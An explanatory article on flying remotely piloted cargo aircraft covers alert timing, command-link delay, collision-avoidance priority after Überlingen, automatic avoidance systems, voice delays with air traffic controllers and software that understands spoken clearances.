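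With the single alert, pilots often skipped the call when they had time for it. When they had less than 15 seconds, they still waited for approval in 47% of encounters, compared with 20% in the simulation with a separate warning. Slow responses caused 79% of the losses of well clear attributed to pilots with the single alert, and 13% with the separate ones. The displays also differed between the simulations, so the alerts may not explain the whole improvement. But the results are consistent with the idea that pilots need to know how much time they have before they can decide whether to ask for approval.

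### Thirty seconds on the cargo flight

Suppose the light aircraft turns towards the cargo aircraft and sets off a warning 30 seconds before the loss of well clear. In Fern's second simulation, pilots took about 4 to 5 seconds on average to begin responding to a warning and another 4 to 6 seconds to enter and send a manoeuvre. The table rounds these times up and adds invented figures for the link, the radio call and the turn.

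| Step | Asking the controller first | Manoeuvring first |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the ground station | 1 second | 1 second |
| Commander notices and begins to respond | 5 | 5 |
| Radio call and reply | 12 | 0 |
| Commander enters and sends the turn | 6 | 6 |
| Command reaches the aircraft | 1 | 1 |
| Aircraft turns far enough | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 23 |

An aircraft turning at the standard rate changes its heading by 30 degrees in ten seconds. Ten seconds is less than the 25 allowed in the earlier example because it covers only the time until the aircraft is on a course that will miss the traffic, whereas the earlier figure covered the time until the aircraft had moved clear of it.

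Asking the controller before manoeuvring takes five seconds too long, even with no delay on the voice link, whereas manoeuvring first leaves seven seconds to spare. After a corrective alert, the slowest average time from alert to command in Fern's simulation was 27 seconds, which often included a call to the controller. Adding 2 seconds for the link and 10 for the turn brings the total to 39 of the 60 seconds available.

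These are averages, so many responses will take longer. The margin also depends on the link's delay. If the round trip takes 10 seconds instead of 2, even a commander who manoeuvres before asking anyone takes 31 seconds, which is too late.

Some encounters leave too little time from the start. In a third simulation described by Fern, intruders accelerated towards the unmanned aircraft about 10 seconds before a loss of well clear. Pilots responded in 7.0 seconds on average with a warning alert, and in 11.6 seconds when the first urgent alert was a resolution advisory. They lost well clear in 99% of these encounters overall. The warning still seemed to help, since the average closest distance was 0.65 nautical miles with it and 0.50 without. However, the researchers changed the simulator during the trial and did not test the difference statistically.

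### Displays that inform, suggest or direct

NASA (2016) distinguishes displays by how much help they give in choosing a manoeuvre. An informative display shows the traffic, and the pilot works out what to do. A suggestive display shows a range of possible manoeuvres, usually by colouring the headings and heights to avoid. A directive display gives a single manoeuvre.

In *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, Rorie and Fern (2015) had nine UAS pilots try four displays. This was the simulation with the single alert. Two of the displays loaded a recommended manoeuvre into the controls, ready to send. The later simulation, with separate alerts, compared a basic traffic display with three suggestive ones. Fern reports the results of both:

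| Simulation and display | Average time from alert to first command | Predicted losses of well clear that happened |
|---|---|---|
| First: no manoeuvre loaded (two displays) | 14.2 and 16.3 seconds | 13% and 14% |
| First: manoeuvre loaded (two displays) | 10.7 and 9.9 seconds | 7% and 3% |
| Second: basic display | 24.2 seconds after a corrective alert, 7.7 after a warning | 9% |
| Second: suggestive displays (three) | 18.3 to 27.0 seconds after a corrective alert, 9.3 to 10.4 after a warning | 0% to 4% |

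Loading a manoeuvre saved time mainly because pilots had less to enter. In the second simulation, however, pilots with the basic display responded fastest to warnings but lost well clear most often, presumably because some turned quickly in an unhelpful direction. The NASA experiment *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* also supports showing headings and heights to avoid, because its sixteen pilots had significantly fewer losses of well clear with displays that did this.

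Pilots in Rorie and Fern's study carried out manoeuvres fastest with directive guidance, but preferred a tool that let them test their own ideas. In the second simulation, pilots with such a tool were the slowest to respond to corrective alerts, taking 27 seconds, although they mostly stopped using it when a warning sounded. A test tool therefore seems reasonable with 60 seconds left. The commander may know that the controller has just sent an airliner to the right, which guidance based only on the light aircraft would not account for. With 30 seconds left, a range of safe headings is more useful, and one recommended heading might be better still.

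### How long to wait for a late command

When the link is slow, the aircraft may have to choose between avoiding traffic by itself and waiting for a command already on its way. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) treats this as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which each action leads to the next situation with known probabilities.

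The model describes an encounter by six quantities: the other aircraft's position relative to the UAS along two horizontal axes, the difference in height, the other aircraft's speed and heading, and the relative vertical speed. Every second, the UAS either waits or starts an avoidance manoeuvre chosen by its own software. The other aircraft may change speed, turn, climb or descend at random. For example, it is equally likely to turn at any of five rates, ranging from 5 degrees a second left to 5 degrees a second right.

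Starting an avoidance manoeuvre earns a reward of zero and ends the process. Waiting for a second earns

1 − min(1,220/m, 122/h)

where m is the predicted horizontal miss distance and h the difference in height, both in metres. If the aircraft will pass 2,440 metres apart, waiting earns at least 0.5 whatever the difference in height. If they will pass 610 metres apart with 61 metres between their heights, waiting costs 1. Distance in either direction is enough to make waiting worthwhile, just as it is enough to remain well clear.

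The value of a situation s is then

V(s) = max{0, E[R + γV(s′)]}

R is the reward for waiting, s′ is the situation one second later, E is the average over the other aircraft's possible movements, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The aircraft should wait only while the expected value of waiting is above zero.

Tabassum and Bai turned the solution into a map of waiting times. The wait for each situation is the average of the times at which the possible paths would lead to a loss of well clear, weighted by probability. Most waits were between 5 and 10 seconds, and the longest was 40. Waits were shorter for head-on encounters than for overtaking ones. In flight, the aircraft waits if the mapped wait is at least 4 seconds and a separate check predicts no imminent loss of well clear. Otherwise its own software takes over.

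If a late command is still safe when it arrives, the aircraft follows it. If not, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, then one in the same plane, and finally any safe manoeuvre. For example, if the commander's order to turn 20 degrees right arrives too late to be safe, the aircraft might turn 40 degrees right instead. If no right turn is safe, it would turn left, and if no left turn is safe either, it would climb or descend.

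Tabassum and Bai simulated 10,000 encounters under each of several arrangements. When the delay varied around an average of about 5 seconds, waiting increased the number of commands received by 16% and reduced by 88% the number of times the aircraft handed control to its own software for lack of one. Cases in which the software overrode an available command fell from 7,564 to zero.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the software modified 68,019 unsafe commands instead of overriding them. Across the arrangements with waiting, 84% of modified commands kept the commander's chosen direction. The rest kept only the plane of movement, so an order to turn right, for example, presumably became a left turn. If that average applies here, the software changed the direction of about 11,000 commands, and a commander might reasonably call each one an override.

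No simulated encounter ended in a near mid-air collision. With waiting, fewer encounters led to a loss of well clear, but the share of sampled flight time spent in one apparently rose by about a fifth, from a very low level. Tabassum and Bai class the risk as "remote" on an FAA scale of events per flight hour. But they calculate their figure by dividing the share of time spent in a loss of well clear by the total hours simulated, so simulating twice as many hours would halve it. The comparison between arrangements is useful, but the figure does not show that waiting is safe enough for service.

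The pilot was also a computer model, which chose manoeuvres using guidance software. The study therefore shows how to preserve more of a commander's decisions, but not that those decisions are better. The study's model has no term for how much the commander's judgement improves the outcome, unlike the general rule for asking.

### Why a resolution advisory outranks a controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, the standard collision-avoidance system for airliners. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

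| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, whose crew acknowledges it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
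| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two workstations, with his main telephone lines out of service and a visual conflict warning switched off during maintenance. He did not know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend.

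According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. TCAS would also normally have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A fixed order of priority is therefore valuable even if the automated system's manoeuvre is no better than the controller's. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so each crew must be able to rely on the other to comply.

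It is better to put the TCAS advisory ahead of the controller's instruction. TCAS issues an advisory only when other means of separation have failed or been insufficient, so the controller may already have made a mistake. The controller also works from older information. At Überlingen, the radar screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. The BFU doubted that a new instruction at that point could have reliably prevented the collision.

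The rules in 2002 did not make clear whether pilots should put a collision-avoidance advisory or a controller's instruction first. International guidance allowed pilots to use their own judgement, and the Tupolev's flight manual put air traffic control first. The BFU recommended that pilots follow an advisory regardless of any contrary instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, held that advisories take priority over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, as FlightGlobal reported in *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

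The BFU also wanted aircraft to send their advisories to controllers automatically. This matters even more for a UAS, because the commander learns of the advisory over one link and may have to report it over another.

### Letting the aircraft follow the advisory

Pilots are expected to respond to a TCAS advisory within 5 seconds, which remote pilots have found difficult. In NASA's early tests of ACAS Xu, a newer system for large unmanned aircraft, remote pilots could not respond fast enough with the ground station used. Each part of the study had only five participants (Rorie, Sadler and colleagues, 2019, *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results*).

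ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which the FAA is developing to succeed TCAS. Some versions can command a turn, a climb or descent, or both together. US standards assume that a pilot responds to corrective alerts and warnings, but allow the aircraft to carry out resolution advisories automatically.

Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2023), in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR with Automated Maneuvering*, tested automatic responses with twelve helicopter pilots in a simulator, using ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version of ACAS X. The automation began each manoeuvre within 1 second, while pilots flying by hand took about 2. Responding to earlier alerts made far more difference than automating the manoeuvre. The pilots lost well clear in just over half of the encounters, with or without automation, when told to ignore those alerts, and in 7.5% when they could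 respond to them.

Automation saved only a second because the pilots were on board, used a control stick and had practised on repeated encounters. On the cargo aircraft, it would also save the time signals take to travel to the ground station and back. Smith and colleagues' pilots responded to corrective alerts in about 4 seconds, nearly 14 seconds faster than remote pilots in an earlier study, who used a mouse and keyboard and had to call a controller.

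The pilots disengaged the automatic avoidance manoeuvre in 8 of 120 encounters, most often because the aircraft was getting close to the ground. They disengaged the automatic return to course in 14 encounters, usually because it would have turned them back towards the traffic. Seven of the twelve pilots preferred the automatic version.

In October 2023 NASA tested ACAS Xr in flight over Long Island Sound. A computer-controlled Sikorsky S-76 helicopter flew scripted encounters with a second helicopter while pilots on both stood ready to intervene. When ACAS Xr issued an advisory in cruise, additional software converted it into a flight path, which the S-76 usually flew automatically. Rorie and Smith report 33 planned encounters, one of which they discarded. The pilots did not override any advisories.

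The trials still exposed faults. In one encounter, the S-76 made a 122-degree turn in the same direction as the traffic, which prolonged the conflict. In two others, ACAS Xr ordered a climb, then level flight, then a climb again, and the pilots thought the change to level flight came too soon. Once, the additional software failed to stop a turn after ACAS Xr had cancelled it. In another encounter, ACAS Xr ordered the helicopter to level off while the other aircraft was still descending towards its height, and the test conductor called off the run.

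The pilots overrode none of the advisories, but this is weak evidence that pilots would always accept them. These pilots could see the other helicopter, knew the encounters were scripted, and stayed above 1,500 feet, where the ground was not a concern. In an earlier simulation, pilots failed to comply with as many as 40% of advisories in some conditions, most often because they were near the ground.

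Alert timing was also hard to get right. Scott Howe, one of the test pilots, told Aerospace America that designers have to balance the risk of distracting the pilot with too much information against the risk of alerting the pilot too late. With the smaller limits meant for airports, pilots felt the advisories left them no margin for a slow or mistaken response.

### Taking control at the last moment

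The US Air Force has used a different kind of automatic protection on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path of an escape manoeuvre and takes control only when that path comes too close to the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The pilot can override it at any time.

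The software's designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The software waits to intervene until almost no pilot would deliberately continue, which avoids most disagreements about what the pilot intended.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived towards the ground. The system pulled it up while the instructor, flying another aircraft, was telling the student to recover. Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that F-16 pilots generally trusted the system and that reports of saves increased their trust. The pilots' main concern was that the system might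 interfere with a manoeuvre they intended.

Waiting until the last moment suits a fighter avoiding the ground better than a cargo aircraft avoiding traffic. The ground is mapped and does not move, but another aircraft may turn while the cargo aircraft is trying to avoid it. A turboprop cargo aircraft also cannot pull up as sharply as a fighter such as an F-16, so its software has to act earlier, when the commander might still have a good reason to continue.

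The cargo aircraft has to avoid both the ground and other traffic, and a manoeuvre that avoids one can bring it closer to the other. The version of ACAS Xr that Smith and colleagues tested had no terrain data, and eleven of their twelve pilots reported having to go against its vertical guidance because they were too close to the ground. A remote commander with a slow link might not be able to cancel an automatic descent in time, so the aircraft needs its own terrain map, and its software has to put avoiding the ground ahead of any advisory to descend.

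## Working with air traffic controllers

A collision-avoidance system's order takes priority over a controller's instruction only when a collision threatens. Otherwise, the commander normally follows the controller, who arranges the other traffic assuming that each aircraft will turn soon after being told to.

On the cargo flight, this matters most at the third moment. The aircraft has flown 15 nautical miles of its detour round the storm, on heading 053, when the controller needs to move it out of an airliner's way and says, "Cargo Four Two, turn right heading one one zero."

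### The path of one instruction

The controller speaks a new heading over ordinary aviation radio to a receiver on the aircraft. The aircraft converts the sound to data and sends it down the command link to the ground station, where the commander hears the instruction and reads it back. The readback returns by the same route. The commander then enters the heading, the ground station sends it up the link, and the aircraft turns. The controller sees the turn after the radar picture updates.

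*Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay*, by Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, describes this voice route as the one currently assumed for unmanned aircraft. An onboard system that understood speech would make the route much shorter, because the controller's voice would only have to reach the aircraft. The table compares the two routes. The voice delay, the commander's reply time and the time to enter the heading are rounded from research described below, and the other figures are invented.

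| Step | Through a remote commander | Directly to the onboard system |
|---|---|---|
| Controller speaks | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Voice crosses the command link | 1 | 0 |
| Commander or software begins to reply | 3 | 1 |
| Readback | 3 | 3 |
| Pause in case the controller corrects the readback | 0 | 2 |
| Commander enters the heading | 10 | 0 |
| Command reaches the aircraft and the turn begins | 2 | 1 |
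| Radar shows the turn | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 31 | 19 |

At 190 knots the aircraft covers 1.6 nautical miles in 31 seconds and 1.0 nautical mile in 19 seconds. Most of the time saved comes from not having to enter the heading by hand. The software needs a deliberate pause after the readback to give the controller time to correct a mistake. The commander's ten seconds at the controls already provide that time.

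### What the controller needs to know

A controller who expects this aircraft to respond like an airliner may leave too little room for the turn. In Hayashi and colleagues' simulation, the controllers knew from a briefing that one call sign belonged to an unmanned aircraft, but nothing on the radar screen marked it. Afterwards, seven of the eight controllers wanted a marker. Four preferred to have it in the data block, the few lines of text beside each aircraft on the screen, and three preferred a different symbol for the aircraft. The eighth thought controllers should treat manned and unmanned aircraft identically.

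Opponents of a marker share that view and add that it would clutter the screen and require new software and procedures. Their argument holds for an unmanned aircraft that responds like any other. But the word "unmanned" is only a rough guide to how an aircraft will respond. One with a fast ground link may answer almost as quickly as an airliner, while another takes several seconds longer. An expected response time in the data block would probably help a controller more.

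The controller also needs to know what the aircraft will do next, and in particular whether its commander is about to avoid traffic that the controller is already dealing with. Who is responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of other traffic depends on the class of airspace. *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, by Bleakley and Sunil, describes these responsibilities for unmanned aircraft flying under instrument rules. In classes A to C, controllers separate the aircraft from all other traffic. In classes D and E, they separate it only from other instrument flights, so its commander must keep clear of flights under visual rules. In class G, the commander must keep clear of all other traffic.

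Bleakley and Sunil report simulations around Rotterdam airport in which professional controllers handled a large unmanned aircraft among ordinary traffic. With detect-and-avoid displays, remote pilots could spot a conflict at about the same time as the controller, or earlier. The pilot may then be preparing a left turn while the controller is about to order a right one, so Bleakley and Sunil want procedures for agreeing on one solution quickly. Controllers adapted quickly to the unmanned aircraft, although its manufacturer, General Atomics, paid for the research.

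The same simulations tested a procedure in which the controller lets the remote pilot use the traffic display to keep a safe distance from another aircraft during the approach. This could replace the instruction to follow another aircraft by sight, which the FAA bars controllers from giving to unmanned aircraft.

Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *NASA's UAS Integration into the NAS*, summarise an early experiment in which remote pilots and controllers both found radio communication easier when the pilots had a traffic display, probably because both groups were then looking at a similar picture. The display made no measurable difference to the distances between aircraft.

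The controller needs to know whom to call if the radio fails. The FAA's 2019 advisory committee wanted a telephone number in the flight plan, but the number is of little use if the controller needs a minute to find it.

### Why a short delay causes overlapping calls

Pilots on board also take time to answer. Hayashi and colleagues cite a study that found an average gap of 3.3 seconds between the end of a controller's turn instruction and the start of the pilot's reply. During that gap, everyone on the frequency hears the same silence. A voice link that adds even a second of delay creates a different problem, because the commander hears the frequency late and may start talking over somebody who has already begun.

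Controllers call such an overlap a step-on. It can block one or both messages and sometimes produces a loud squeal. If the one-way delay is d, the commander cannot hear anyone who began speaking in the last d seconds, and nobody else will hear the commander for another d seconds. Anyone who starts to speak within this window of 2d will overlap with the commander. If other people begin calls at random, once every m seconds on average, the chance of an overlap is

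1 − e^(−2d/m)

The table applies this to an invented busy frequency, with a call every 15 seconds, and a quiet one, with a call every 45.

| One-way delay | Busy frequency | Quiet frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 400 milliseconds | 5% | 2% |
| 900 milliseconds | 11% | 4% |
| 2,000 milliseconds | 23% | 9% |

In practice, speakers take turns, so their calls are not randomly timed. When a controller addresses the commander by call sign, the others usually wait, so the delay only lengthens the silence before the commander replies. Overlaps are more likely when the commander has to start the conversation, for example to ask for a turn away from traffic.

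### Testing three delays

The FAA allows at most 350 milliseconds of delay between a controller and other users of its voice system. Adding 40 milliseconds for the radio signal and onboard equipment gives the usual limit of 390. An unmanned aircraft would probably exceed this limit even with a good link. Hayashi and colleagues estimate a delay of about 400 milliseconds for a link through ground stations and 900 for one through a satellite in geostationary orbit.

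They tested both of these delays, along with one of 2,000 milliseconds to represent a long satellite route. Eight retired controllers each worked with a different remote pilot. Each pair completed six 45-minute runs, covering the three delays in heavy traffic (16 to 22 other aircraft in the controller's sector) and light traffic (8 to 12). The simulated aircraft was a twin-turboprop freighter flying at about 190 knots from Oakland, California, to Ukiah, a small airport without a working control tower. Only the unmanned aircraft's voice link had a delay, and none of the participants knew how long it was.

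| Measure | Result with a 2,000-millisecond delay | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping calls involving the remote pilot | 1.75 more per run than with 400 milliseconds | Heavy and light |
| Corrective traffic alerts that became warnings | 5 of 16 runs, against 2 of 16 with 400 milliseconds and none with 900 | Heavy and light |
| Controllers who changed how they used the radio | 6 of 8 | Heavy |
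| Controllers' willingness to handle another such aircraft | Lower than with 900 milliseconds | Heavy |
| Controllers' workload | Higher than with 400 milliseconds in light traffic | Heavy |

The result for overlapping calls is the most convincing because it fits the mechanism and overlaps between other speakers did not increase. It is plausible that the alerts became warnings partly because remote pilots had to wait for a gap on the radio or repeat a blocked call before they could turn. However, the difference between five runs and two is small, and the shortest delay produced more warnings than the middle one.

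Controllers rated their workload about 1.2 points higher on a six-point scale with heavy traffic and the longest delay than with light traffic and the shortest delay. Traffic probably accounts for most of this difference, because ratings across all three delays were about 1 point higher in heavy traffic than in light traffic.

The controllers' comments show more clearly how the delay affected their work. Some ignored the unmanned aircraft when they were busy, some gave it priority and made the manned flights wait, and some called it only when they had time to wait for the answer. A commander cannot tell which of these a particular controller will do. If a busy controller ignores the cargo flight, a request to go round a storm could go unanswered.

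### How this fits with earlier results

Two earlier experiments had also delayed only the unmanned aircraft's communications, and neither found serious harm. Vu and colleagues (2014) delayed the remote pilot's replies by 1.5 or 5 seconds, equivalent to one-way delays of 750 and 2,500 milliseconds. The longer delay caused more overlapping calls, but controllers still rated it acceptable. Comstock and colleagues (2015) tried delays of up to 1,800 milliseconds in moderate traffic and found no effect on controllers' workload, though the controllers predicted that a long delay would be disruptive in heavier traffic.

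These results agree with Hayashi and colleagues' more than they seem to. In all three experiments, a controller with time to spare could accommodate one slow aircraft. When Hayashi and colleagues added enough traffic to use up that time, the controllers' ratings got worse.

Controllers' opinions may also understate the problem. Several of Hayashi and colleagues' participants said a long delay did not trouble them much because they regularly dealt with slow pilots. Similarly, when Bell Telephone Laboratories added delays to its own staff's telephone lines in the 1960s, most callers did not notice, and those who thought the call was poor tended to blame the other person for being inattentive or interrupting.

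The FAA derived the 390-millisecond limit from a simulation in which every aircraft on the frequency had the same delay, so it may be stricter than necessary for one unmanned aircraft in a quiet sector. Hayashi and colleagues found no major harm at 400 or 900 milliseconds, but they do not call these delays safe. The people playing the other pilots were more patient than real pilots, overlapping calls remained partly audible, and commands to the aircraft had no delay. The sector also had only one unmanned aircraft, and ten would come closer to the conditions behind the FAA's limit.

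The evidence on link delays of 2,000 milliseconds is strong enough to justify precautions in busy airspace. Hayashi and colleagues suggest leaving more space around the aircraft, limiting the traffic or the number of unmanned aircraft in each sector, and giving commanders a separate radio or ground line. A ground line would avoid the slow link, but other pilots would no longer hear the commander's calls unless somebody relayed them onto the frequency.

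### How long the aircraft takes to comply

In the table for the turn instruction, the voice link accounts for only about one of the 31 seconds. The commander's controls can make a much larger difference. Fern and colleagues summarise an experiment that compared three ways of complying with a clearance. Remote pilots edited waypoints on a map, entered a heading, speed or height for the autopilot to hold, or flew by hand with a stick and throttle.

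| Controls | Time to start using them | Time to enter the change | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 6 seconds | 33 seconds | 15 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Autopilot settings | 1 | 9 | 21 | 31 |
| Stick and throttle | 4 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

The "everything else" column is the total minus the two measured steps. Even with the best controls, the other parts of the response took more than 20 seconds, presumably including listening to the instruction and reading it back.

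With waypoints, the commander's part of the turn example would take 39 seconds instead of 10, and the total would rise from 31 seconds to 60. A stick and throttle would cut the total to 26 seconds, but a slow command link impairs flying by hand the most. A heading box for the autopilot is therefore the sensible choice for the cargo aircraft, and waypoints should be kept for changes such as the storm detour, where the commander has minutes to spare.

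Controllers can tolerate some delay in an aircraft's response. In *Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues tried to find out how much by computer simulation. Three streams of aircraft merged on their way into a regional airport. Each simulation had 100 flights, of which 10, 30 or 50 were unmanned, and software acted as the controller. They varied the response time from 0 to 120 seconds, measured from the controller's decision until the controller saw the aircraft begin to manoeuvre. They also varied the share of messages that never reached the aircraft from 0 to 50%.

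No aircraft came too close together when the response time was 30 seconds or less and fewer than 20% of messages were lost, even with half the traffic unmanned. Near the airport, "too close" meant within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In the worst case, with a 120-second response time and 50% of messages lost, between 15 and 22 pairs of aircraft came too close. The larger unmanned aircraft, an ATR 72, did worse than the slower and more manoeuvrable Cessna 208.

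A lost message does more harm when the response is slow. Suppose the controller repeats an instruction only if the aircraft has not turned after the full response time. With a 30-second response and 20% of messages lost, one instruction in 25 fails twice, and the aircraft turns at least 90 seconds after the first attempt. With a 120-second response and 50% of messages lost, one instruction in four takes at least six minutes. A missing readback would alert a human controller much sooner, but only if the message was lost before it reached the commander.

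Average arrival delays fell when unmanned aircraft responded late or not at all, because they skipped some of the turns that would have kept them apart. In one set of simulations with 50 ATR 72s, the average delay fell from 96.5 to 48.5 seconds as the response time rose from 0 to 120 seconds. An airport that judged an unmanned service by its punctuality could therefore miss a growing danger.

The thresholds of 30 seconds and 20% are useful for comparing designs, but they are not safe limits. Bulusu and colleagues increased the response time in steps of 30 seconds, so the real threshold could be well above 30. It could also be lower in practice, because the simulation had no wind or navigation errors, and its controller never got tired or overloaded. They ran each of the 180 combinations only once, and because message losses were random, a second run might have given a different count. The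 aircraft also had no detect-and-avoid equipment, which could have prevented some of the losses of separation. The 31-second total for the cargo aircraft therefore does not prove danger, but it leaves little margin if the controller has to repeat the instruction.

### Who spoke to controllers in 2026

Two American companies flew converted Cessna Caravans, a single-engine turboprop often used for freight, in demonstrations in 2026 that resemble the cargo flight.

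According to Joby Aviation, software flew the aircraft on the company's flight across the United States, but the remote pilot spoke to controllers. The company's remote supervisors worked from California and from Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina, up to 2,323 miles from the aircraft.

That distance alone need not cause a noticeable delay, since a radio signal covers it in about 12 milliseconds. The type of link matters more, because a signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes about 240 milliseconds to go up and come down, not counting processing time.

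Joby Aviation also reports that the aircraft flew into Phoenix Deer Valley, a very busy airport for private and business flying, and rerouted around thunderstorms while crossing the country. This is encouraging evidence that one such aircraft can fit in with normal traffic. The company's headline result, that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs, does not show how quickly the aircraft complied with clearances or how much extra work it caused controllers.

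Reliable Robotics flew its Caravan in October at Albuquerque International Sunport. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) describes the airport as New Mexico's largest commercial one, with military and civilian traffic in class C airspace. According to *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026), the company's system can taxi, take off, fly the route and land under a remote pilot's supervision. Ryan adds that the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was on board.

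It is less certain who spoke to the controllers at Albuquerque. Somebody almost certainly did, because aircraft normally need two-way radio contact to enter class C airspace. The remote pilot is the most likely candidate. The company's co-founder Robert Rose told Fortune (2020) that on its future cargo flights a pilot at a ground station would monitor the aircraft and talk to air traffic control. But he was describing a plan six years before the flight, and a safety pilot could have used the radio instead.

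### Letting the software use the radio

Software on the aircraft could take over the radio as well. For the turn instruction, it would have to complete five steps.

1. Recognition. It converts the controller's speech into words.
2. Interpretation. It identifies the call sign as its own and extracts the order: a right turn to heading 110.
3. Check. It compares the order with the aircraft's abilities and the flight's limits, such as terrain, fuel and distance from the storm.
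4. Readback. It repeats the order aloud. The check has to come first because the controller will take a readback as agreement.
5. Action. It gives the autopilot the new heading, unless the controller corrects the readback.

In *Design Considerations for a Variable Autonomy Executive for UAS in the NAS*, Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues describe a NASA system that processes spoken instructions from controllers and replies to them. It combines commercial speech recognition with rules written for air traffic control. The rules label individual words, group them into concepts such as a runway or a heading, and then assemble a complete instruction that the navigation software can use. The system also reads clearances back, reports when it has found traffic that the controller mentioned, and makes requests, such as for permission to land.

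Interpreting a controller's instructions requires some knowledge of flying as well as of language. Suppose a controller tells an aircraft landing on runway 31 to "intercept the downwind on the right 45". The instruction doesn't include a heading, so the aircraft has to calculate one. The runway's heading is 310, and the downwind leg runs parallel to it in the opposite direction, on a heading of 130. Joining that leg at a 45-degree angle from that side requires a heading of 085.

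Other instructions leave the pilot some choice. A controller may tell a pilot to turn when convenient, follow a particular aircraft and leave room for two departures. NASA's system can accept such instructions too. If it couldn't, controllers would have to dictate every heading, which would be much more work.

An onboard system would also avoid the voice delay. Some controllers who handle traffic near airports told Lowry and colleagues that they expect a pilot to reply within three seconds. If the one-way delay is 900 milliseconds, the link uses up 1.8 of those seconds, so the commander has to begin answering within 1.2. At 2,000 milliseconds, even an instant reply would arrive too late. Controllers can send some clearances as text, but Lowry and colleagues consider this too slow for busy traffic close to an airport.

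Speech recognition is the weak point. Lowry and colleagues report that their system still produces correct interpretations when it gets 2% to 4% of words wrong. If errors are independent and equally likely on every word, the nine-word turn instruction has a 17% to 31% chance of containing at least one error, and the three digits of the heading have a 6% to 12% chance. The software can cope only if most errors fall on words that do not matter or that the context can correct. Context shows that "turn right heaving" should be "turn right heading", but it does not show that "one one zero" should be "one two zero".

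The 2% to 4% is also a tolerance for errors, not a measurement of accuracy on real controllers. In the drone tests, the experimenters played the controllers and a computer on the ground recognised their speech. The software worked well with strong radio signals, but Lowry and colleagues thought it needed further work to handle weak and noisy ones. An overall word error rate is therefore a poor basis for approving even a much better modern recogniser. A regulator should ask how often the recogniser gets the call sign, the direction and every number right, on real and noisy frequencies.

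Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a system for places where pilots mostly organise the traffic themselves. According to Aerospace Testing International, it uses six cameras to find other aircraft, and speech recognition to understand and answer pilots and controllers. The researchers trained it on traffic patterns, images and radio calls from two airports in Pennsylvania. It would suit the end of the cargo flight, where local pilots agree on a landing order by radio. When the university described the system in August 2022, it had flown only in simulators, sharing the airspace with one simulated aircraft under human control. Those flights show that the parts can work together, but they did not test a busy circuit, where there might be six pilots and two might talk at once.

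A less ambitious design would have the commander do the talking and use speech recognition to fill in the heading box at the ground station. The commander would check the number against what he or she had heard and press "send". This could remove most of the ten seconds of typing, but the commander might stop checking. In the 1999 study of automatically loaded clearances that Olson describes, pilots became less likely to notice an impossible instruction.

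### Clearances that are misheard or unsafe

The software or the commander might hear "zero one zero" instead of "one one zero". From heading 053, a right turn to 010 would be a turn of 317 degrees. That heading does not fit the rest of the instruction, so a simple check can catch the error and prompt a request to repeat it. If the misheard heading is 100, however, the instruction is plausible and passes the check. Only the readback can then reveal the mistake, and the controller must be listening carefully to notice it.

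An instruction that everyone has heard correctly may still be unsafe. From the aircraft's position on the detour, heading 110 points almost directly at the storm, now about 29 nautical miles away. The aircraft can hold that heading for about three minutes before it reaches its commander's limit of 20 miles from the storm. The commander should still accept the turn, because the airliner is the more urgent problem. The commander should also tell the controller at once that the aircraft will need to turn left again within three minutes, so that the controller can plan for it.

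If there is high ground two miles ahead on the new heading, the commander should answer "unable", the standard word for refusing an instruction, and give the reason. The aircraft stays on its last clearance while the controller finds another solution. After refusing, the commander may choose a different heading only in an emergency.

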